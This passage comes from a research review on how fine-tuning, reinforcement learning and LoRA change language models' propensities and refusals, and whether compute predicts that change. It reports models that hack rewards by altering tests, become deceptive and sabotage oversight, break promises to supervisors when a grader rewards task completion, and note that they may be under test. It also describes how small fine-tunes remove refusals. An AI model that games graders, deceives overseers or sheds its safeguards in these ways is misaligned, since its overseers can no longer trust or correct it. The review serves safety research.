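Propensities can change early in a run, too. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reported that GPT-4o became mildly misaligned and slightly incoherent after only 5 to 10 steps on ordinary human-written datasets. In an experiment described on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic tested whether training a model on synthetic documents would affect reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the developer did not intend, such as by altering the tests that check a program. Most of the change came within the first 64 steps, or about 59 million tokens. Anthropic concluded that the extra documents in its larger dataset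 made little difference.

Changing the learning schedule, which controls how far the weights move at each step, did not help either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong run that learned the task equally well while staying better aligned on other questions.

### Undoing the change

Reversing emergent misalignment takes even less training than causing it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues took the GPT-4o copy trained on 6,000 insecure answers and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score was down to 0.1 percent, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 percent. (The researchers give the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another. Multiplying the steps out gives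 140.)

The repaired model had therefore received about 2 percent more fine-tuning than the misaligned one, yet it behaved far more like the original model. A prediction based only on total compute would wrongly rank the repaired model as the more changed of the two.

After 180 steps, though, some kinds of misbehavior had not returned to their original levels on a broader set of tests. The model repaired with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, so the health advice seems to have suppressed the wider effect without fully undoing the original training. The researchers don't claim that other kinds of misalignment are as easy to reverse.

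### Doubts about the measurements

The 40 percent that Turner and colleagues found can't be compared directly with OpenAI's results, because Turner and colleagues used the graders from the original study by Betley and colleagues, while Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a stricter one. Under OpenAI's definition, a model that says it would like more power is misaligned only if it also shows malice or promotes something illegal or unethical.

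The OpenAI judge also classified satirical or absurd answers as incoherent, and the researchers replaced incoherent answers with new samples. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more satirical or absurd answers, which may partly explain why they scored slightly lower than models trained on subtly wrong advice, which is harder to spot when checking the data.

Another problem is the choice of questions. Betley and colleagues chose 44 questions that might bring out misaligned behavior, not a sample of what users normally ask. Ten of them concern health, which is close to the training data for a model fine-tuned to give bad health advice. This can't explain the whole effect, because bad advice about cars or mathematics caused a similar degree of misalignment. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues describe the effect as uneven across questions, so the average rate depends on which questions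 the testers include.

All the strongest results also come from data that researchers deliberately made bad. With natural human-written data, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own accurate documents has much less reason to expect broad misalignment than one whose data is full of errors.

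A score of zero isn't conclusive either. The OpenAI team trained one model to cheat on real programming tasks. The model gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions, but on other tests it was more deceptive than before and more likely to sabotage oversight.

### When models learn to cheat

Misalignment can also appear when nobody supplies bad examples. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks from the company's real training environments. Models that learned to hack the reward also became misaligned on unrelated tasks, according to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, studied the same process outside Anthropic's production environments and found some of the same effect, as the "(Some)"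 in their title indicates.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues tested reinforcement learning more directly by rewarding OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers. Each answer earns only a single number, which gives the model much less information than a written example. The training still caused significant misalignment in many subjects, and the misalignment grew as training went on. Later versions also became more incoherent, so the researchers chose the latest version that still gave mostly sensible answers. Within such a run, more compute means more misalignment, at least while the model stays coherent.

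In reinforcement learning, unlike in supervised fine-tuning, the starting model mattered. A version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version. The researchers suspect this is because the model learns from its own answers, so its initial behavior affects which answers can be rewarded.

### One reinforcement-learning run, early and late

OpenAI's full o3 model went through a much larger reinforcement-learning run, aimed at making it more capable. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI examined checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during that run. None of them had received safety training. The researchers wanted to measure reward-seeking, the tendency to do whatever is supposedly rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores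 a model's answers during training.

A model that follows its grader and one that follows its developer act alike whenever the two agree, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them well. Højmark and colleagues therefore fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its task.

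| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each row compares copies of the same starting model, trained with matched compute on matched sets of documents with opposite content. The runs were small. In similar experiments on programming style, each copy trained on about 20 million tokens, or 1/750,000 of a 15-trillion-token pretraining run. That was enough to determine whether the late checkpoint nearly always broke its promise or nearly always kept it.

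Comparing the two rows shows that the same kind of documents changed the late checkpoint's behavior about five times as much, in percentage points, as the early checkpoint's. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports the same pattern on a second honesty test, which involved falsifying regulatory reports.

The programming-style experiments covered more of the run. The documents gave the grader and another party opposite preferences on harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their preferences among those three changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

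This is the best evidence so far that a propensity can grow with reinforcement-learning compute, but it comes from one run, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. The early and late checkpoints used in the honesty tests hardly differed on simpler measures. Both mentioned graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. Within a single run, a later stage always means more compute, so the experiment can't separate the effect of compute from the effect of training stage.

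*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it does show that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a measurable rise in reward-seeking.

Models trained specifically to hack rewards differed as well. On one measure of programming style, the ordinary gpt-oss-120b shifted 33 points toward the grader's preference, while a reward-hacking version shifted 86 points. A reward-hacking version of Kimi K2.5 shifted far less. Redwood Research, which trained both reward-hacking versions, had also judged that the Kimi model learned hacking less thoroughly.

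Newer finished models don't show a steady rise in misbehavior either. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17 percent of test runs, compared with 36 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. However, in 41 to 51 percent of samples, Astra's output mentioned that it might be in a test. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rate substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

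### Why some traits spread and others don't

Reinforcement learning can make a trait more common even if the trait itself doesn't earn reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average of a trait changes in a population under selection. In the equation's simplest form, a trait becomes more common if individuals that have it tend to have more offspring, whatever the reason. In training, reward takes the place of offspring.

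In the paper's simplest experiment, a small artificial model chose from a fixed list of actions. The researchers kept the reward function the same in every setting and varied only the properties of the trait. Traits became more common when they correlated with high reward and less common when they correlated with low reward. For example, if honest answers happened to score slightly worse than evasive ones, the model would become more evasive without anyone intending it.

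Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework measures each training pressure that makes a trait more or less common, so that developers can address the root causes of misaligned traits.

*Physics of RL*, a forum post with a mathematical toy model, proposes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

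Two fine-tuning runs that use the same compute could produce quite different propensities if one trains on more varied tasks. Suppose each run has 1,000 batches. If all the batches come from one task, a trick that works only on that task can be rewarded in every batch. If they are split evenly across 100 tasks, each task-specific trick can be rewarded in only ten batches, but a habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 1,000.

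In the post's model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still win if the training is varied enough. Each time its starting probability drops tenfold, the variety must increase by a roughly constant factor to make up for it.

### Compute, content or stage?

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a way to put these influences into one equation, which it also takes from population genetics. Let p be the share of answers that show a certain behavior when reinforcement learning begins. The equation works with the log-odds of that share, L = ln(p / (1 − p)), because a share can't go below zero or above one. Let g be the behavior's advantage, meaning how far its rewards lie above those of the alternatives, measured in standard deviations. If g stays constant, the simplest version of the equation is

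L after t batches = L at the start + k × g × t

where k is a constant of the training method. The table uses k = 0.01 and 1,000 batches, both chosen for illustration.

| Share at the start | Advantage g | Share after 1,000 batches |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.5 | 60% |
| 0.1% | +0.5 | 13% |
| 1% | −0.5 | 0.007% |

All three cases involve the same amount of training. The content of the training, including what the grader rewards, determines g and therefore whether the behavior spreads or dies out. Earlier training determines the starting share. Compute affects only t, which determines how far the behavior moves in the direction set by g.

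The report's tests support this. Its researchers fitted the constant to a single run and used it to predict the reward gains of 318 runs, and the correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79. They also used that constant and measurements taken before reinforcement learning to predict whether a misbehavior would grow or shrink under different reward functions.

Developers also try to shape how a model tends to behave by changing what it is trained on. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues built a dataset of realistic situations in fields such as health, science and education to train traits such as truthfulness and fairness. They wanted to know whether reinforcement learning on good behavior in these fields would carry over to other fields. In its assessment of several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that biased reasoning had become less common across its successive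 models, which it tentatively attributes to changes in its training environments.

So in small runs, propensity depends far more on the content of the data than on compute. Compute matters more in long runs because it can amplify even a slight advantage. By the equation, an advantage of 0.05 over 10,000 batches has the same effect as one of 0.5 over 1,000. That would fit the o3 results if working out what the grader wants helped only a little on each task, but on nearly all of them. It would also fit the failure on Olmo 3 if that model's training gave the habit less of an advantage, or if the habit was rarer to begin with.

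The one-third rule would apply to neither kind of change. Fine-tuning on a few thousand wrong answers uses far less compute than the rule's threshold, and the rule doesn't cover a run like o3's, in which OpenAI was training its own model.

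## Does training fewer weights with LoRA limit the change?

LoRA can limit how much new material a model learns, but it does little to protect the model's refusals, even though it often trains less than 1 percent as many weights as full fine-tuning. If training fewer weights led to smaller changes in behavior, the number of trained weights might be a better test than compute of which modified models need a review.

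### How LoRA works

Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables called matrices. Each matrix takes a list of numbers that describes a token and turns it into a new list. Suppose a matrix W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16,777,216 weights. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. LoRA freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + γBA

A has r rows and 4,096 columns, B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. A compresses the token's 4,096 numbers into r numbers, and B expands those back to 4,096. The rank, r, is the number of independent directions in which this adapter can change the layer's output. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves as before until training begins.

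At rank 16, A and B each contain 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers, or 0.8 percent as many as W contains.

LoRA mostly saves memory. For every weight it adjusts, a training program must store the latest correction and running averages of earlier ones, often at higher precision than the weight itself. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025), full fine-tuning takes roughly ten times as many chips as running the same model, while LoRA takes only slightly more than running it does.

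Compute falls much less. Full fine-tuning takes three steps per token (one forward and two backward), each of N² multiply-adds for an N × N matrix. LoRA skips only the last, which works out a correction for every weight, and spends 6Nr multiply-adds on the adapter instead. Its compute as a share of full fine-tuning's is therefore

(2N² + 6Nr) / 3N² = 2/3 + 2r/N

The last term, 2r/N, is also the number of trained parameters divided by the number of parameters in the matrix. The table applies this to the 4,096 × 4,096 example.

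| Rank | Numbers trained | Share of the matrix | Compute per token, compared with full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 131,072 | 0.8% | 67.4% |
| 256 | 2,097,152 | 12.5% | 79.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 16,777,216 | 100% | 100% |

Raising the LoRA rank from 1 to 256 multiplies the number of trained parameters by 256 but increases compute by less than a fifth, so a rule based on one is a poor guide to the other. The usual formula of 6 operations per parameter per token overstates the compute of a LoRA run by up to half, because the true figure is a little over 4.

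### How much a low-rank update can learn

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) was the first thorough comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning on hard tasks, and LoRA did worse. The experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on programming and mathematics, using LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. After 20 billion tokens of Python code, the best LoRA model solved 22.4 percent of a set of programming problems. Full fine-tuning reached about the same score after 4 billion tokens. LoRA used less compute per token, but it still needed nearly four times as much compute in total to reach that score.

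LoRA also disturbed the model's other abilities less. After training on programming questions, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4 percent on three tests of common sense and school science, compared with 50.9 percent for LoRA at rank 64. In mathematics, though, LoRA at rank 256 caused nearly as much forgetting as full fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) confirmed that LoRA usually causes less forgetting, even when the model learns the task equally well with both methods. LoRA could cause more forgetting at high learning rates, which mean larger adjustments at each step.

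None of these experiments measured refusals. Biderman and colleagues started from a base version of Llama 2, which had not been trained to follow instructions or to decline harmful ones.

Thinking Machines later found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning in most ordinary uses if it covers all the model's layers and has enough capacity for the data. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate separately in each condition. They measured supervised fine-tuning by prediction error, whereas Biderman and colleagues used test scores.

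| Study | Training | LoRA rank | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues | 20 billion tokens of Python code | 256 | 22.4% of problems solved, against 26.3% for full fine-tuning |
| Biderman and colleagues | Programming questions and answers | 16 | 35.8%, against 49.7% |
| Biderman and colleagues | Programming questions and answers | 256 | 49.8%, against 49.7% |
| Biderman and colleagues | Mathematics questions and answers | 64 | 62.4%, against 64.2% |
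| Thinking Machines | General instructions and worked reasoning | High | About the same prediction error |
| Thinking Machines | General instructions and worked reasoning | Low | The same at first, then slower learning |
| Thinking Machines | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 1 | The same peak accuracy |

The result for reinforcement learning makes sense because the method gives the model very little information. In one experiment, the model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems. If the grade on each answer carries one bit, the run supplied about 320,000 bits. A rank-one adapter covering every layer of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that information.

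The same reasoning suggests why low rank doesn't protect refusals. Thinking Machines cites research in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, so the rank-one adapter could hold about 6 million bits. Written examples contain roughly 1 bit per token at most. The 100 examples Yang and colleagues used to remove refusals total about 25,000 tokens and would take up about 1/240 of the adapter's capacity. O'Brien and colleagues' 305 million tokens of scientific text would need about 50 times its capacity. This is a crude estimate, since a model can learn a lot from a text without memorizing it, but it fits the earlier finding that teaching new knowledge takes much more training than changing whether a model answers.

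### Where refusals sit in the weights

A small update could also have a large effect if refusals depend on a small part of the model. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the parts of two Llama 2 chat models that matter for refusals but not for general ability. These made up about 3 percent of the weights. Removing them reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's refusals from all 100 harmful requests to fewer than 10. Its average score on six general tests was 58 percent before the removal and stayed above 50 percent afterward.

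Wei and colleagues got a similar result when they looked for directions instead of individual weights. Fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions in each matrix, or about 2.5 percent, accounted for most refusals. In one case, removing such directions left general accuracy at 58 percent while the model stopped refusing 71 percent of the harmful requests.

A LoRA adapter of rank r can change a weight matrix in only r directions, but this limit offers little protection if refusals depend on fewer than 100 directions. An adapter of rank 16 or 64 could affect many of them, and it may not need to affect them all. Springer and colleagues similarly theorize that a model's safety depends on a few sensitive directions.

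However, refusals don't depend on a fixed set of weights that a developer could lock. Wei and colleagues froze the weights most important for safety and fine-tuned the rest on ordinary examples from the Alpaca dataset. The table lists the share of harmful requests the model then failed to refuse.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
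| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing two-thirds of the weights considerably reduced the damage to safety when fine-tuning on 10 examples, but hardly reduced it with 100. In this experiment, the amount of data predicted the damage much better than the number of trained weights did. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism.

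Other researchers doubt that a separate safety region exists. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found that harmful and helpful training move the weights in strongly overlapping directions. An ordinary update may therefore move the weights in the same directions as a harmful one, and nobody could tell the two apart by direction alone. This doesn't necessarily contradict Wei and colleagues, who showed that removing a small part of the model can break refusals, because fine-tuning may break them elsewhere.

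Low-rank updates can affect what a model uses to recognize harmful requests. *SaLoRA* (2025) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a Llama 2 chat model to recognize unsafe prompts paired with safe replies. After LoRA fine-tuning, the classifier's accuracy fell by more than 10 percent at every layer tested. This doesn't prove that refusals fell equally, because the model could still represent the distinction in a form the original classifier can't detect.

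### LoRA and full fine-tuning side by side

TamperBench is the fairest test of whether LoRA protects safeguards, because it tuned each method separately for every model. Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best at about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, so a comparison at equal learning rates could make LoRA look safer than it is.

Hossain and colleagues tuned full fine-tuning and LoRA for effect on harmful data, and measured an average StrongREJECT score of 0.82 after full fine-tuning and 0.81 after LoRA with ranks from 8 to 64. The most damaging method in the benchmark, which averaged 0.84 and had the highest score for 14 of the 21 models, also trained only a LoRA adapter. Training fewer weights therefore gave these models essentially no protection against a determined attacker.

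LoRA fine-tuning can do large damage even by accident, such as when a company trains on its own documents without searching for the worst settings. In *HyperSafe* (2026), LoRA fine-tuning on tasks such as instruction following and commonsense reasoning raised the average share of harmful replies from 1–5 percent to 19–31 percent.

In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) found no such consistent decline. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on about 20,800 ordinary conversations, using LoRA and three other methods that train few parameters. Across 235 fine-tuned copies, the share of safe replies to 330 harmful requests fell by an average of 2.6 percentage points, a drop that was not statistically significant.

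The average hides large differences between methods. LoRA and IA³, which trains only a few lists of scaling factors for each layer, tended to preserve or improve safety. Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning lowered safety more often, even though they change none of the model's own weights and only train a short string of artificial tokens placed before the user's text.

The starting model also mattered. P-Tuning caused its largest drops in Mistral, while Llama was stable under all four methods. Training for five passes through the data instead of one took five times as much compute but made little difference. Taraghi and colleagues excluded 19 copies that could no longer hold a sensible conversation, so their results leave out some of the most heavily changed models. They also didn't test full fine-tuning, so we can't tell from the study whether LoRA is safer than adjusting every weight.

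The direction of an update can matter even when its rank stays the same. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which removes parts of a finished LoRA update that don't fit the difference between a safety-trained model and the same model before safety training. It requires no further training. For Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on school mathematics, the most accurate ordinary LoRA version gave harmful replies to 6.9 percent of unsafe prompts, and the most accurate SafeLoRA version to 3.2 percent. Their task accuracy was almost equal, at 68.5 and 67.8 percent. But the method isn't reliable, since on science questions it raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's rate of harmful replies from 5.7 to 9.7 percent.

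### Is rank a better predictor than compute?

If rank predicts how much safety changes, models trained at higher ranks should consistently lose more safety. *SPQR* (2025) found this pattern in image-generation models fine-tuned on harmless data at ranks 4, 8 and 16. However, these models' safeguards may not fail in the same way as a chatbot's refusals.

*Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) tested a much wider range, from rank 4 to rank 512. Lower ranks were more vulnerable to training data with errors meant to make the model worse in general, while higher ranks were more vulnerable to backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on unwanted behavior. With clean data, performance was stable at every rank. These tests didn't measure refusals either, but they show that a lower rank isn't always safer.

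Rank also matters only modestly when developers use LoRA to make a model safer. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports a slight effect, with very high ranks improving safety less and very low ranks reducing general performance more. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) recommends LoRA over full fine-tuning for teaching refusals. Full fine-tuning changes the weights in many more directions, and the paper suggests that this is what harms reasoning. Low-rank training can add refusals as well as remove them.

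Neither rank nor the number of trained parameters predicts the change in refusals better than compute does. A rule that exempted LoRA would exempt the most damaging method in TamperBench. The exemption would be no safer for propensities, since Turner and colleagues produced broad misalignment with a rank-one adapter on a single matrix.

Rank is more informative about dangerous capabilities, because an adapter with few parameters can't store a large body of new facts. A low rank is therefore some evidence that supervised fine-tuning didn't teach the model a whole hazardous field. It is much weaker evidence after reinforcement learning, where rank one was enough to match full fine-tuning in mathematics. A low rank also doesn't rule out that training brought out knowledge the model already had.

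## Which measurements predict the change better than compute?

Several measurements detect changes in refusals that compute does not reflect, but nobody has yet shown that any of them works across many models, datasets and kinds of safety-relevant change. Most compare the fine-tuned model's answers, output probabilities or internal activity with the original model's. The most promising one scores the training data before fine-tuning starts.

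### The Joint Research Centre study

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a study by outside experts, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden et al., 2025), which proposes two ways to judge how much a modified model's behavior has changed. One is to measure the change directly. The other is to estimate it from a proxy, such as the compute or data used in the modification. Using a proxy is usually faster and cheaper.

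Testers can measure the change directly by comparing the two models' capability profiles. They score both models on four broad cognitive abilities and add up the sizes of the differences. If the original scores 3, 4, 2 and 5 and the modified model scores 3, 4.5, 2 and 4, the distance is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The researchers prefer this sum to the largest single difference because it keeps growing when successive modifications change different abilities.

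A capability profile leaves out refusals and propensities. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that it omits propensities but leave propensity profiles to future work. Yang and colleagues removed a Llama 2 model's refusals, and its results on general tests hardly changed, so its capability profile would probably be almost the same as the original model's.

Testers can also compare individual answers. For this the study suggests CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement), a measure from Goel, Struber and colleagues' *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025):

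CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement on a set of multiple-choice questions. For each question, testers multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products, then average over all questions. The agreement expected by chance, c_exp, depends on the average probabilities p1 and p2 that the models give to the correct answers. With m options per question, it is

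c_exp = p1 × p2 + (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) / (m − 1)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than between two independent models of the same accuracy.

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly and always assign probability 1 to the option they choose. Then c_exp, the agreement expected by chance given their accuracy, is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. If they choose the same option on 90 questions, CAPA is about 0.71. Comparing their test scores would show no change, even though they chose different options on 10 questions.

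When a model spreads probability across several options, its CAPA score against an exact copy of itself can be low. For example, if it always gives the correct option a probability of 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each, c_obs and c_exp are both 0.52, so the score is 0. A regulator would therefore have to use the original model's score against itself as the baseline for the modified model's score. A simpler version of CAPA avoids this problem by using only the chosen answers, but Goel and colleagues found it less informative.

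Pacchiardi and colleagues favor capability profiles because a general-purpose model has to handle many kinds of tasks, while CAPA depends heavily on which questions the testers choose. That dependence could be useful for safety, since a tester worried about virology could use only virology questions.

### Testing a proxy before using it

The study's possible proxies include money, compute, the amount and variety of data, and the strength of the modification, such as the number of parameters changed. Like merging, quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) can change a model's behavior with almost no computation. The researchers also stress that removing a skill is much easier than adding one, so the same amount of compute can have very different effects.

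They therefore propose testing the proxies separately for each common method, such as supervised fine-tuning with LoRA:

1. Choose the quantities that describe the modification.
2. Design experiments that vary them systematically.
3. Run the experiments on several models.
4. Measure how far each modified model's capability profile is from the original's.
5. If the quantities predict that distance well enough, turn the threshold for behavioral change into a threshold for the proxy.

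No published study seems to have carried out all five steps. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (March 2026) still described the framework as a proposal. Fraser and colleagues' experiments come close, but they measured compliance with unsafe requests rather than capability profiles. The European Commission's one-third rule in effect starts at the fifth step.

A provider might also want to show in advance that a given amount of fine-tuning cannot change the model's behavior beyond some limit. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can do this and doubt that anyone will develop one soon. With deep learning, there is generally no way to guarantee what a model will learn from data nobody has seen yet.

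*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) discusses the narrower promise of a failure rate for a whole training recipe, including versions the developer has not yet trained. That could suit a company that retrains its own model the same way every month, but it wouldn't help a lab that has published its weights and can't know what recipes other people will use.

### Distance in weights and in outputs

Researchers can measure how far fine-tuning moved the model instead of looking at the training process. The simplest way is to treat the weights as coordinates and calculate the distance between their old and new values. If a model had only two weights and fine-tuning moved them from (3, 4) to (3.3, 4.4), the change would have a length of 0.5, or 10 percent of the original length of 5.

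KL divergence measures movement in the model's outputs. At every position in a text, a language model gives each possible next token a probability. If p is the original model's probability for a token and q is the fine-tuned model's, the divergence at that position is

KL = sum of p × ln(p / q) over all tokens

Suppose the original model begins its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 90 percent of the time and with "Sure" 10 percent of the time. After fine-tuning, the shares are 60 and 40 percent. The divergence is

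0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.4) ≈ 0.23.

If the fine-tuned model refused only 10 percent of the time, the KL divergence would be 1.76. These examples use forward KL, which measures from the original model to the fine-tuned one. Swapping the two models in the first example gives 0.31 instead of 0.23, so researchers have to specify the direction.

Researchers usually average the divergence over many tokens, which can hide an important change. If the divergence is 1.76 at the first token of a reply and zero at the next 99, the average is less than 0.02. Averaging over prompts causes a similar problem. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) shows mathematically that a model can stay within a limit on average safety loss and still get worse on a considerable share of safety prompts.

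### Which distance predicts forgetting?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how well these distances predict forgetting, the loss of abilities a model had before fine-tuning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings. Among models that performed equally well on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier ability than those trained with supervised fine-tuning.

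To find out why, the researchers used a tiny network that they could retrain many times. They first trained it to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones and to recognize pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it only on the digits and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The table lists R², the share of the variation in forgetting that each measure explains.

| Measure | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL divergence | 0.96 |
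| Reverse KL divergence | 0.93 |
| Total variation, another distance between output probabilities | 0.80 |
| Distance between internal activations (two versions) | 0.52 and 0.55 |
| Distance between weights (three versions) | 0.34 to 0.58 |

The researchers measured KL divergence on the new task alone, so they didn't need a list of everything the model might forget. They also worked out which set of correct labels would move the network's outputs least. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that forgetting depends more on how far the outputs move than on the training method.

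In the Qwen models, forward KL still explained 71 percent of the variation. The study didn't include compute in its comparison, so it doesn't directly show that KL predicts forgetting better than compute does. But reinforcement learning normally takes more compute for the same prompts, and here it caused less forgetting.

Later papers found a less consistent link between KL divergence and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and datasets, or an R² of only about 0.27. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate link on one dataset. On another, models that had diverged further often lost less of their ability to follow instructions, though there were only six runs for each combination of model and task. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports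 serious forgetting after reinforcement learning in models that process images as well as text. It notes that KL divergence on the new task doesn't measure how far behavior has drifted on old ones.

### Does KL divergence predict safety loss?

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) addresses the question more directly than the work of Shenfeld and colleagues, who did not test refusals. Sabbaghi's team gave safety training to four Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and to a Mistral model, then fine-tuned them all on school mathematics. They varied the learning rate, the number of epochs (one or two), and whether they used LoRA.

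The models' safety scores fell as KL divergence grew, but larger models lost less safety at the same divergence. At a divergence of about 0.3 per token, helpfulness had nearly collapsed in all of the models. Every run used the same mathematics dataset, so the experiment can't show whether KL divergence would correctly rank a dangerous dataset above a safe one.

Reinforcement learning reduces refusals in some experiments but not in others. In *CFA* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 98.3 percent of harmful prompts both before and after reinforcement learning on school mathematics. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach two versions of a model to find greatest common divisors. The versions differed in the final stretch of their pretraining. Both reached about 59 percent accuracy on the task, but the refusal rate fell by 16.9 percentage points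 in one and 6.1 in the other.

Measuring KL divergence on harmful prompts is a more direct test of safety. *DataShield* (2026) found minimal divergence on such prompts after fine-tuning on harmless examples that it had rated as low-risk. However, anyone who has already run harmful prompts through both models could read the answers instead. KL divergence might still reveal a weakening of safety too small to change most answers.

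### Refusals inside the model

Researchers can also measure how far fine-tuning moves a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, but the total distance is a poor guide to safety. *Safety Anchor* (2026) fine-tuned a model on harmful examples while strictly limiting how far its activations could move. The model became harmful again, even though its activations moved much less than in ordinary harmless fine-tuning. Someone fine-tuning a model could therefore stay under a limit on total movement and still remove the safeguards.

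In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) measure movement only along a small group of directions in the original model's activations that lead it to refuse. During fine-tuning, they track how strongly harmful requests still activate those directions and how far the directions have rotated. They also calculate an interference score, which is how much of the change from each training step falls along those directions. If a change has a length of 5 and its part along the refusal directions has a length of 3, the score is 0.6.

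Asif and Mohammadi Amiri fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on only ten harmful examples. As the model complied with more harmful requests, those requests activated the refusal directions less, the directions rotated further, and the interference grew. They conclude that general forgetting alone does not explain the loss of safety. They then penalized movement along the refusal directions during ordinary fine-tuning, and the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models they tested stayed about as safe as the originals. This is better evidence than a correlation because limiting the movement also limited the loss of safety.

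The pattern is much weaker among models that other people have fine-tuned. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) audited 20 public versions of Llama and Qwen models. They compared each with the official instruction-trained model on 15 tests of safety, hacking, excessive refusal and general ability. They also measured how much the weights had changed in one matrix halfway through the model, and how similar the two models' refusal directions were, where 1 means that the direction has not moved.

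| Public model | Trained for | Weight change | Refusal-direction similarity | Loss on safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO (Llama, 1B) | Conversation | 18.3% | 0.18 | 14.2 points |
| code-instruct (Llama, 1B) | Programming | 18.3% | 0.41 | 3.1 points |
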